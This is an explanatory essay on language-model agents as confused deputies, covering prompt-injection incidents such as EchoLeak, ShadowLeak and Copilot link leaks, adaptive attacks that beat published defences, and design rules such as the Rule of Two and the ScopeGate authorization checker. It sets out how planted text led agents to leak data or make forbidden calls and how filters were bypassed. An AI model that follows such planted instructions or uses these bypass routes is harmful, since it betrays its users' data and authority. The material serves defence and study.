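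The proof is short because the rule already forbids authority from growing along the way. Recording every relevant cause is harder, and Gallo makes no claim about causes missing from the record. Legitimate deputies also need exceptions to the rule. A Tymshare customer's request carries no authority over the statistics file, so the compiler could update the file only through a step that explicitly adds the operators' authority. Someone would have to decide when to allow that step.

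## Whether a language model agent is a confused deputy

The argument for calling a language model agent a confused deputy has three premises. The first is that the agent has authority that the author of some text in its input lacks. In the Paris example, the agent, unlike a hotel reviewer, can spend the user's money. Most useful agents meet this premise, though an agent that only summarises public web pages for its own user has little authority for an attacker to use.

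Another premise is that the text can designate an action or a target. Agents let an attacker influence more than Tymshare's compiler did. A customer could supply one file name, and the compiler's code determined everything else. Text that an agent reads can affect which tool the model requests, every argument in the request and the steps that follow.

The remaining premise is that nothing records whose authority a tool call rests on. The surrounding software just adds the login to the call. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* contrasts this with a direct request to a service, which arrives with the caller's identity. A sentence in a chat has no such identity, so unless the software adds the caller's identity before the call runs, the agent acts on its own authority.

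This premise is true of many agents, but developers can build agents for which it is false. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe two records a system could keep. A *delegation graph* records who passed authority to whom, which shows what authority is available for a call. A *provenance graph* records where each piece of content came from, which shows whether that authority should be used for a call prompted by that content. They argue that a system needs both to make a decision about a tool call.

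An agent that satisfies all three premises can meet the earlier definition of a confused deputy. But either the agent's user or an outsider may have written the text, and a defense that works against one may do nothing against the other.

### Users who ask for too much

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, reserve the term "confused deputy" for attacks by the agent's own user. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access or influence b. A confused deputy attack occurs when a logged-in user starts a task, the agent accesses some target during it, and

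(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to use the human resources database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the employee sees the salaries. They conclude that the agent should act with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

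Read literally, the condition is too broad. It would also cover a shop's agent that looks up stock levels for customers who cannot query the database themselves. Karp's public web server presents the same difficulty. The salary query is an attack because the agent has its database permission for a different purpose, and the condition does not include purpose.

A large incident of this general kind became public in 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June that intruders had briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. Instructions for getting Meta's AI support assistant to reset account passwords had begun circulating on Telegram.

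According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, people locked out of Instagram could ask the assistant to have a password reset link sent to their e-mail address. Because of a bug in what Meta called "a separate code path", the system sent the link without properly checking that this address matched the one on the account. The recipient could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. Meta maintained that the assistant itself had "functioned as intended".

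The entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people as affected. This Week in Security reported this as the number of people whose accounts had been compromised, and Stack Overflow's article states that attackers took control of more than 20,000 accounts. But Meta's letter describes its count of 37 users in Nebraska as an upper bound, since the real owners may have made some of the resets. If Meta compiled the overall total in the same way, the number of stolen accounts is probably lower than 20,225.

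The incident fits the definition of a confused deputy. A stranger chose the account and the address, could not have issued a reset link alone, and succeeded because the system had permission to issue links to account owners. The incident is weaker evidence about language models because, according to Meta, the missing check belonged to ordinary code, and a web form connected to the same code would have sent the same links.

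Stack Overflow's article argues that the model still mattered, because a human support worker would have noticed a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery e-mail and refused. In this view, organisations had relied on staff judgement for part of their authorization, and lost that check when they replaced the staff with an agent. That is plausible, although support staff can be fooled too.

The article's proposed fix is to take the requester's identity from the logged-in session and refuse anyone who does not own the account. This would solve the salary problem but work badly for account recovery, because people who are locked out have no session as the owner. The check would turn away the users the assistant was built for. Meta planned to compare the e-mail address with the account's existing details before starting a reset.

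Quarkslab, a security company, demonstrated a session check on a deliberately flawed medical assistant it had built. The assistant had a tool that fetched the history of whichever patient the model named. The testers logged in as one patient, asked for another patient's history and received it. They then added a sentence to the system message restricting the model to the logged-in patient's history, and the same request failed. But when they submitted a web page containing a hidden instruction, the assistant disclosed the other patient's history again.

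Finally, they restored the original, weaker system message and changed the tool to compare the requested patient with the one in the login session. The planted instruction no longer worked. The demonstration used a single small model, Claude 3 Haiku, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. But the repaired tool blocks access to the other patient's record whatever the model requests, which no wording of the system message could guarantee.

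### Outsiders who plant text

Quarkslab's repair worked because the testers wanted a record that the logged-in patient had no right to see. If the assistant could also send e-mail, an outsider's web page could lead it to send the patient's own record to the outsider. The session check would let the tool fetch that record because the patient is entitled to it. Limiting an agent to its user's permissions stops users from exceeding them, but it does not stop an outsider from planting text that makes the agent use those permissions on the outsider's behalf.

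Siu and colleagues define this attack separately, as indirect prompt injection. For them it occurs when two things are true of an action:

- *Unauthenticated source:* an instruction that led to the action came from a source that has not proved its identity to the system, such as a web page.
- *Misaligned action:* the action does not serve the task the user set.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise customers' e-mails, and one of the e-mails tells it to send all the customer data to an outside address. If the agent does so, it follows an instruction that comes from an unauthenticated source and does not serve the user's wishes. A recipe's instruction to bake at a certain temperature also comes from an unauthenticated source, but it is not an attack, because following it serves the user's wish to cook the dish.

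In another of Siu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and text on the recipe website tells it which of the user's payment methods to use. They consider it a violation if the agent obeys, because only the user should choose the payment method. But they also state that the purchase serves the user's task, so the case is not indirect prompt injection by their own definition.

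Their general formula for a secure action does not rule it out either. The formula allows instructions from an unauthenticated source as long as the action serves the task, but it already requires every action to serve the task, so the condition on sources is redundant. This is a serious gap because the payment example is the closest parallel to Tymshare's billing file. The task is the one the user wanted, but an outsider supplies a single value they had no right to choose.

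The definition and the formula also assume that someone can tell which text caused an action. Software can record everything the model read before it requested a tool call, but the record does not show which part the model acted on. Siu and colleagues describe identifying that part as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Current methods give only coarse approximations.

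### A changed target or a changed aim

Hardy's compiler at Tymshare was still compiling when its output went to the wrong file. The agent in the payment example also keeps its original task. An agent that was summarising e-mails and starts sending out customer data has taken on a new task, which Hardy's compiler never did.

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that developers want agents to be able to change course. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both. Tool documentation also has to change what an agent does, or the agent could not learn to use the tools. Prompt injection works through the same ability to change course. Christodorescu and colleagues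 distinguish harmful changes from useful ones by where the new instruction came from and how much it changes what the agent does.

They compare this to *dynamic code loading*, in which a program fetches more code while it is running. Web browsers do this constantly, because most pages contain scripts, often from other companies. To limit the danger, browsers let a site list which outside scripts may load and isolate outside content in a frame. Browsers also restrict which data a script can read, and can check that a script has not changed since the site's developer approved it.

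These protections work because a browser can identify the address a script came from and confine what the script does. Agents lack both abilities. The source of an instruction in a model's input is hard to establish, and the nearest equivalent to confinement inside a model is training it to rank some instructions above others, which works only some of the time. A website's owner also decides which code belongs on the page, whereas an agent's user often gives incomplete instructions and expects the agent to find the rest as it works.

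Code loading is the better comparison for an agent that has taken on a new task. Hardy's capabilities stop a customer from substituting a file they may not use, but an agent with a new task can misuse every permission it properly holds without any substitution. It is like Capsicum's isolated compression process after an attacker has taken it over, so the defence has to restrict what the agent can reach.

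The agent still meets the definition of a confused deputy, which concerns only the outcome. Code loading explains how the attacker gains control, but the attacker's power to do damage comes from the agent's authority, as it does with any confused deputy.

Surapani and colleagues, who treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, list three differences from the operating-system case:

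- *The decision is probabilistic.* Given the name BILL, the compiler overwrote the file every time. An agent's response depends on its whole input and can vary between runs, so it may ignore a planted instruction in testing and follow it later.
- *The authority is spread out.* The compiler had two sources of authority, the customer and Tymshare. An agent's authority may come through a user, the company that deployed it, the software that runs it, other agents and outside services.
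- *The request arrives as content.* The customer typed BILL where the compiler expected a file name. A planted instruction is part of an e-mail, a document or a tool result, with nothing to mark it as a request.

Agents still meet the definition of a confused deputy despite these differences. Authority was already spread out in Close's printing example, which involved a user and three websites. The other two differences make the problem harder to fix. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine building memory protection on a hardware safeguard that worked only most of the time. A checker that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets 1% through, and an attacker can search for those. Because the request arrives as content, software also has no single field to check, like the compiler's file name.

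### The claim that models are "inherently confusable"

Developers can repair a classical confused deputy, as Tymshare did. In an article for the NCSC, David C argues that they cannot do the same for language models, because these models do not distinguish instructions from data.

The article names three kinds of defence: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise instructions over data that looks like instructions, and telling the model which parts of its input are data. According to David C, all three try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

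David C recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks and distrusting any product whose makers claim it can stop them. If an application cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack and the failures may give an early warning.

David C writes in one place that the risk "can't be mitigated", and in others that there is "a good chance" it never will be, at least not in the way that parameterised queries solved SQL injection. The weaker version is better supported. Without a built-in distinction, a model offers no guarantee, but this does not show how often a well-trained model will fail.

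The claim is also about models, not whole systems. The model in Quarkslab's repaired assistant was as easy to confuse as before, but it could no longer obtain another patient's record. David C therefore places most emphasis on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

The natural reply is that training can make failures rare enough to accept. Organisations give people authority even though people also misread documents and fall for forged requests. Whether failures are rare enough depends on how often the agent fails when someone is trying to make it fail.

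### What attackers achieved against published defences

Many researchers test a defence with a fixed list of known attack texts. An *adaptive* attacker instead studies the defence, tries an attack, and revises it based on the result. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

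Most of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the others to stop users from obtaining harmful content. Evaluators had originally reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of the defences, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them. They gave their automated attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computing power an attack would need.

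Their results for some of the injection defences were:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
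| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Nasr and colleagues caution against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they did not test every defence on the same tasks. Comparing different attacks on a single defence is more informative. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks may therefore show only that a model has learned to resist those attacks.

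Detectors failed partly because many of the successful attack texts did not look harmful or openly try to override the user. Making a detector stricter also reduces how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. Siu and colleagues report that, in AgentDojo's own results, a detector cut attack success by 86%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 69% to 41.5%.

People did even better than the automated attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every case on a selected set of scenarios and defences, compared with 69% for the automated search.

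These results are strong evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks, but weaker evidence against training in general. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier research on image recognition, models became meaningfully more robust when developers searched for new attacks throughout training, though only against the kinds of attack included in the search. The study also predates the models that companies released in 2026.

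### Injection results for models released in 2026

The newer evidence comes mainly from *system cards*, the reports on testing that developers publish with their models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection benchmark from an outside company, Gray Swan. On attacks against agents more generally, Anthropic rated the model broadly comparable to its predecessors.

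Digital Applied (2026) reports from the same card that adaptive prompt injection attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts per scenario.

In September, Anthropic described the next version, Mythos 5.1, as its "most robust model to date" on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The company upgraded the model again two months later (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

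Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside reading of the June card, does not share the favourable view. It concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the card gives such declines less prominence than its reassuring headline. The two assessments could both be accurate, because a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse in another setting. Safeguards can also make it hard to credit training with a low attack success rate, because a test that includes filters around the model measures the combined effect.

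The meaning of a figure such as 0.41% depends heavily on what the testers counted. Suppose it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, and that each attempt had the same independent chance. The probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would then be

1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰ ≈ 56%

At the older model's rate of 2.09%, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds would be about 99%. Real attempts are not independent, since some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so the true probability could be far lower. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the newer model is much more secure than this calculation suggests.

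An attacker can also reach many agents with one text. If 10,000 agents read a planted instruction and 0.41% follow it, 41 of them act for the attacker. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those agents can do, since a company might tolerate 41 misleading summaries but not 41 unauthorized payments.

Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models propose unauthorized actions less often, and they recommend it as a first filter. They argue against relying on it alone because it makes compliance likely but not certain, nobody can verify it against every possible input, and it leaves no record that anyone applied a policy to a particular action. Another reason is that training rewards a model for meeting a measurable goal, which may differ from what the person who granted the authority wanted.

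Resistance to planted text also does little about users who ask for more than they are allowed to have. In the salary example, the instruction comes from the agent's real user and the query serves that user's task, so there is no injection to resist. The model might refuse if it knew that the employee lacked access, but an employee can claim to have it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that Mythos 5.1 has improved at resisting indirect injection but is relatively weak at handling claims of authorization that it cannot verify. Better training could make a model more suspicious of such claims, but to check them the agent needs information from outside the conversation, such as the identity in the login session and its permissions.

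## Echoed text and displayed output

An agent can serve an attacker without calling any tool, because other software acts on the text of its answers. Much of that text is *echoed*, meaning the model copies or restates it from its input. Users usually want this, since a summary of an e-mail should repeat its main points, and someone checking a contract may need the exact wording of a clause. Many users also want pictures or links to sources.

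Chat applications let the model write simple markup, in which a web address placed between certain punctuation marks becomes a link or an image. The application receives the whole answer from the model and treats all of it as the model's own words. It typically has no record of whether an address came from the user's files or from a stranger's e-mail.

### How displaying an answer can leak data

A browser loads the images on a page by sending a request to each image's address, usually without waiting for a click. The address can also contain data, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses people request. If planted text leads a model to write an image address that includes a sentence from the user's mail, the browser sends that sentence to whoever runs the server, and the user may notice only a broken image.

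*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists eleven products with this flaw, including Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard. OpenAI's first fix did not cover ChatGPT's mobile apps. The Mac app, released later, also lacked the protection, and the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT's stored memories exploited that gap. Messaging programs such as Slack and Teams create a similar risk when they fetch a linked page to show a preview.

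The agent and the browser share the role of deputy in such a leak. The agent can read the user's mail, which the attacker cannot, and the browser can send requests from the user's session to outside servers. The attacker needs both, so restricting either one can stop the leak. The test by Rajani and colleagues would miss this leak because it covers only changes to data.

### A link, a script and a terminal

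Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a user's mail and documents. In early 2024, Rehberger found that a planted instruction in an e-mail or shared document could make Copilot search for other messages and put their contents into a link in its answer, written in characters that the screen does not display. Copilot was using the user's right to read their own mail, but the data left only if the user clicked the link. The attack therefore also depended on deceiving the user, much as clickjacking does.

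According to *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, Microsoft took less than a day to close the first report as low severity. That report covered only the invisible characters. Rehberger demonstrated the complete attack in February, and it had stopped working by July. Microsoft did not explain its fix, though Copilot appeared to have stopped displaying links. The low rating was understandable for the invisible characters alone, which became dangerous because the same assistant could also fetch private mail and display links to outside sites.

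DeepSeek's chat site let users upload documents for analysis, and in late 2024 it displayed answers in a way that let web code inside them run, a flaw known as *cross-site scripting*. The browser gives such code the same access as the site's own scripts, which at DeepSeek included the token that kept the user logged in. Anyone who obtained the token could take over the account. The browser was therefore the deputy, lending the code DeepSeek's authority over data the site had stored in the browser. The model needed no access to private data, and limiting its tools would not have helped, because it only had to write out the code.

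Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* reports that DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after an exchange of messages about it, but does not describe the change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the attack as sending the token to an attacker, but the original demonstration only displayed the token in the user's browser. Rehberger thought it would be easy to also send it.

Terminals, the text windows in which people type commands, have a much older version of the problem. They accept *control characters*, invisible codes within ordinary text that change its colour or move the cursor. Depending on the terminal, they can also replace the user's clipboard contents, create links or cause a network lookup. If a program prints a model's answer unchanged, the terminal executes any codes in it.

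Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* demonstrated this with a small program that summarised files and web pages. Models could read control characters and repeat them, so echoing text could be enough for an attack. The deputy was the terminal, which had access to the clipboard and the network. Rehberger wrote the program for the demonstration, so no vendor had a flaw to fix, and the experiment does not show how many real products were at risk. The post proposes printing control characters as visible symbols unless the user asks for them to work. It also notes that these are features of terminals, so printing a hostile log file can have the same effect without a language model.

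The danger is more direct when the answer goes to a program that runs commands. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature that writes terminal commands at the user's request. According to an advisory on GitHub, before 27 September 2024, a hostile web page included in such a request could put the attacker's command in the user's terminal, where it would have the user's authority on that machine.

Sometimes only a person receives the assistant's output. Rehberger reported to Google in June 2023 that a document could turn its own AI-written summary into a scam message with a phone number to call. The issue was still unresolved in December 2024, and Rehberger found that vendors generally responded to such cases with a notice that AI makes mistakes. The attacker exploits readers' trust in the assistant, and no program misuses a permission, so "confused deputy" is a poor description of these cases.

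### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot had another flaw the following year, *EchoLeak* (CVE-2025-32711), which attackers could exploit without the user clicking anything. To answer a question, Copilot retrieved relevant e-mails and files and added them to the model's input, so an outsider's e-mail could end up beside internal documents. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025.

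*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack got past three safeguards. A detector for planted instructions missed the e-mail because it read like an ordinary message to a colleague. A filter that removed outside links from answers did not recognise one way of writing them. The third safeguard was a *content security policy*, a list of the sites from which a page may load material. It excluded the attacker's server but included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request. Copilot's display software requested an image through this service, which then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

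The Teams service is the part of EchoLeak most like Hardy's compiler. It was on the list for legitimate purposes, and it used that position to send a request to an address that an outsider had chosen. The policy checked only where the browser sent its request and could not control where the service sent the next one. Copilot was also a deputy, since it supplied the private data using the employee's right to read it.

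Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before it became public on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content, and that customers can reportedly limit its use of outside messages. They do not establish which change fixed the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers and rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

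Reddy and Gujral worked from published material and did not reproduce the attack, so their comparison of defences is theoretical. They expect strict lists of permitted addresses to stop the leak and labels around untrusted text to fail. They contradict themselves on a third defence, using only internal sources by default. In their table they mark it as failing to stop the leak, but in the text they write that EchoLeak would fail "by design" if Copilot never used strangers' e-mails to answer questions about internal projects. The claim in the text is more convincing, because this defence would have kept the planted instruction from reaching the model.

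They also call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system. That claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier Copilot case, or with Bing Chat, which leaked data through automatically loaded images in 2023. In all three cases, the published evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, so the ability to load an outside image does not by itself make an application dangerous. According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all the published cases, usually by closing the way out. But people who combine tools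 from different makers may recreate all three features, and no single vendor can prevent this.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a broader design rule. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- *A:* it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- *B:* it can access sensitive systems or private data.
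- *C:* it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should have a person approve its actions, or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an e-mail assistant that reads mail from strangers (A) and has access to the whole inbox (B), so it should send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change properties during a session. It might start by searching the web without private data, then permanently lose outside communication as it gains access to internal systems. Any planted instruction would still be in its input, but the agent could no longer send out what it read next.

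Willison (simonw, 2025) objected in *New prompt injection papers* that the rule allows an agent with only A and C, which can still do damage. An agent that reads strangers' bug reports could follow a planted instruction to vandalise a public web page, even if it has no access to secrets. Meta could reply that a page worth protecting is a sensitive system, so the agent would have all three properties. But if B includes everything an attacker might want to change, few useful agents satisfy the rule.

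An agent's ability to communicate externally is also a matter of degree. Willison describes two applications that loaded images only from approved sites and leaked data anyway. Superhuman, an e-mail program, had approved a Google address where forms could store whatever a request contained. Salesforce's agent product had approved a domain whose registration had expired, which researchers then registered. Microsoft (2025) points out that even an agent's choice of whether to call a tool can reveal one bit of information if the attacker can observe the effect.

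A developer who looks only at the model's tools may also miscount the properties. DeepSeek's model had no access to the login token, and Rehberger's terminal program only summarised text. The sensitive access belonged to the browser and the terminal. The developer would have to count the permissions of every program that interprets the model's answer to catch these cases. Meta warns that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

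### Restricting what an answer can do

Chat applications can refuse to load outside images, whatever the model writes. Microsoft calls this a deterministic defence, because it is guaranteed to stop one kind of attack and doesn't need to detect the planted text. The company blocked leaks through images after a report from Rehberger, and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Amazon stopped displaying links in its assistant Amazon Q for Business. This is effective against leaks through clickable links, but it removes a convenient way for users to check the sources of an answer.

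Approving only safe addresses preserves more of the feature, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that nobody can practically list every safe address on the web. According to AI News' *How OpenAI prevents URL based data exfiltration in ChatGPT AI agents*, OpenAI's system instead checks whether the exact address is already public, independently of the conversation, since such an address is much less likely to contain the user's data. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, if a request would send a third party something from the conversation, the software either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. Too many confirmation requests would be counterproductive, because users learn to click through them.

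Anthropic's Claude had a stricter rule against invented addresses. Its page-fetching tool accepted only addresses that the user had entered, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. The addresses worked somewhat like capabilities, since Claude could use the ones it was given but not invent its own. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a way around this rule. A hostile site could offer many links, and the ones Claude followed revealed the user's name, city and employer. Anthropic responded by preventing the tool from following links on pages it had fetched, which fixed the vulnerability but made the tool less useful for browsing.

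None of these restrictions on addresses would reliably stop the DeepSeek script or the terminal codes. For those, developers have to treat the model's answer as untrusted and *encode* it for the software that will display it. On a web page, this means converting the characters that begin a piece of code into a form that the browser displays instead of running. This is close to the repair for SQL injection, and it works because browsers and terminals, unlike the model, reliably treat text as data when it is marked that way.

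Encoding everything would remove tables, colours and links, so developers usually allow some formatting. They then have to consider every place where the answer might appear, because the same text can be harmless in one place and active in another. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The assistant could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and when the user opened one, images in it could send data to an outside site.

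Restrictions on display also have no effect on requests that an agent makes itself. An attacker could exploit *ShadowLeak*, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, by planting an e-mail that made the agent find data in a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from the Deep Research service, so neither the user's browser nor a company's monitoring of its own computers would necessarily have shown the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after receiving a report of it.

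## Tool calls

An agent changes things outside the conversation mainly through tool calls. Suppose a shop gives its support agent a refund tool that takes the original payment, the amount, and the receiving account. A stranger sends an e-mail with a planted instruction to refund somebody else's payment to the stranger's account, and the model requests the refund. If the software checks only that the account number is well formed, the amount is a number, and the agent is allowed to make refunds, the stranger gets the money.

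### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

*Tool exposure* is the choice of which tools the agent may call. The shop made that choice before the e-mail arrived. Limiting tool exposure can't block fraudulent refunds without also blocking proper ones, because both use the same tool. *Per-call authorization* checks a single call and its actual values. Here, it would check whether the person the agent is working for may refund this payment, in this amount, to this account.

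Many systems check arguments against a *schema*, which specifies their form. A schema can reject an account number that contains letters, but not one that belongs to the wrong person. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a demonstration in which planted instructions led an agent to book a trip for $0. A schema that only requires the price to be a number would accept zero. The medical assistant that Quarkslab repaired had per-call authorization, because its tool compared the requested patient with the one who had logged in.

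Like other writers on agents, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) calls tool exposure "capability gating" in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*. Here, "capability" means something an agent can do. In Hardy's sense, a capability for a refund would be an unforgeable reference to one payment that also carried the right to refund it. With an ordinary refund tool, by contrast, the model can write any account number, and the software attaches the shop's payment credentials to whatever the model wrote. This is ambient authority, so the weakness of "capability gates" is not an argument against capability-based security.

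### An audit of three frameworks

Developers usually build the agent loop on a *framework*, a package of ready-made code that sends messages to the model and runs the tool calls that come back. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of specific versions of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. The audit checked whether, after the model requests a call, the code by default compares the argument values with an authorization policy and refuses the call if the values violate the policy or the check itself hits an error.

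LangChain and LangGraph look up the requested tool by name, usually check the form of the arguments, and run the tool. Developers can attach functions that run on each call, but these are meant for observing calls and do not reliably block them. Developers can also require a person to approve calls, but this is not on by default.

LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If the tool does not exist, LlamaIndex sends the model an error message but does not treat the failure as a security event. This is a missed opportunity, since the NCSC article advises logging failed calls.

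Stripe's toolkit lets developers list the permitted actions and use a payment key with restricted rights. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on the amount, currency, customer and several other values that the model chooses. Mellafe Zuvic examined only the public toolkit, and Stripe's servers may make further checks.

Mellafe Zuvic describes these findings as places where the frameworks could be safer, not as vulnerabilities. That seems fair, because the people who build a framework cannot know which accounts a particular shop should pay, and a developer can always put the check inside the refund tool, as Quarkslab did with patient records. But the frameworks could block any tool that moves money until it has a policy, so that a developer who forgot the check would find out during testing.

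Mellafe Zuvic built a mock payment system with LangChain and gave it a fixed model output containing a request to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

### How often models request the forbidden call

The fixed output shows how a framework handles a bad request. To show how often models make such requests, Mellafe Zuvic draws on a companion benchmark that tested 27 models. The planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task, and the benchmark measured the share of trials in which the model attempted it. The trials ran in a sandbox that blocked any real effect, so the figures are rates of attempts, not successful thefts.

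The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models, a ratio of about 3.2. GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-Air made the attempt in every trial, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Mellafe Zuvic argues that the cheaper models matter most because companies are likely to choose them for high-volume routine work, though the paper has no data on which models companies use.

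The two means have no confidence intervals, and both groups included some models with high rates. The gap is large enough to suggest that a company should not assume its cheap model is as resistant as the same developer's flagship, but the means are too rough to predict the rate for any model outside the sample.

A separate experiment compared this wording with a crude demand for the same action:

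| Model | Crude demand | Presented as part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 46% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32% | 52% |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24% | 4% |

The first three models would have looked fairly or even perfectly safe in a test that used only crude demands. Latam-GPT, a model adapted for Latin America, is harder to interpret. Its increase in English could be due to chance, but its decrease in Spanish probably was not. Mellafe Zuvic suggests that the model may be more robust in Spanish, or may have had trouble producing valid tool calls because the test used a compressed version that had to write its calls as ordinary text. A low attempt rate can therefore result from failed tool calls as well as from resistance.

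One author wrote all the attack texts in the paired experiment, and each text reached the models by the same route, in a single exchange. An attacker who could adapt to each model would probably do better, as Nasr and colleagues found with other defences.

### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is *ScopeGate*, a program that sits between the model and the tools and allows or denies each call. It uses no language model. Its checks run in this order:

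1. *Scope:* the operator's policy must list the tool.
2. *Authorization:* every argument that the policy restricts must have a value on the list for that argument, such as a list of verified accounts.
3. *Money ceiling:* for payments and refunds, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a set maximum.
4. *Idempotency:* tools that need protection against repeats must come with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a duplicate request. The key must come from trusted software, not from the model.
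5. *Default deny:* ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every check, and treats any error as a refusal.

The second check is the one missing from the three frameworks. It works only if the list of accounts comes from outside the model. Planted text can change the account the model requests, but not the list ScopeGate checks it against. If the model could add accounts to the list, the same text might corrupt both. Mellafe Zuvic rules out even policies that someone drafted earlier with a model's help, and requires the policy to stay fixed throughout a conversation.

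When Mellafe Zuvic sent the payout request from the LangChain test through ScopeGate, it failed the second check and the account stayed as it was. Three further tests had these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get past the checks | 0 allowed |
| 29 unauthorized calls from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and tried again | 0 allowed |
| 10 legitimate calls | 0 refused |

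The adaptive test ran for 40 rounds. In 11 of them, the attacking model produced nine malformed requests and two harmless ones, which ScopeGate allowed.

The first two results are fairly predictable, because a program that compares an account with a fixed list will refuse any account that isn't on it, however cleverly someone has persuaded the model to request it. The tests can still reveal mistakes in the program, such as an early version's acceptance of an amount with the special value "not a number", which a simple comparison with the maximum did not catch.

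The ten legitimate calls are a small sample. Even if they were a random selection from a real company's traffic, zero refusals would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true refusal rate as high as 26%:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Real traffic would also include new suppliers and customers who have changed banks. A fixed list refuses them until the operator updates it.

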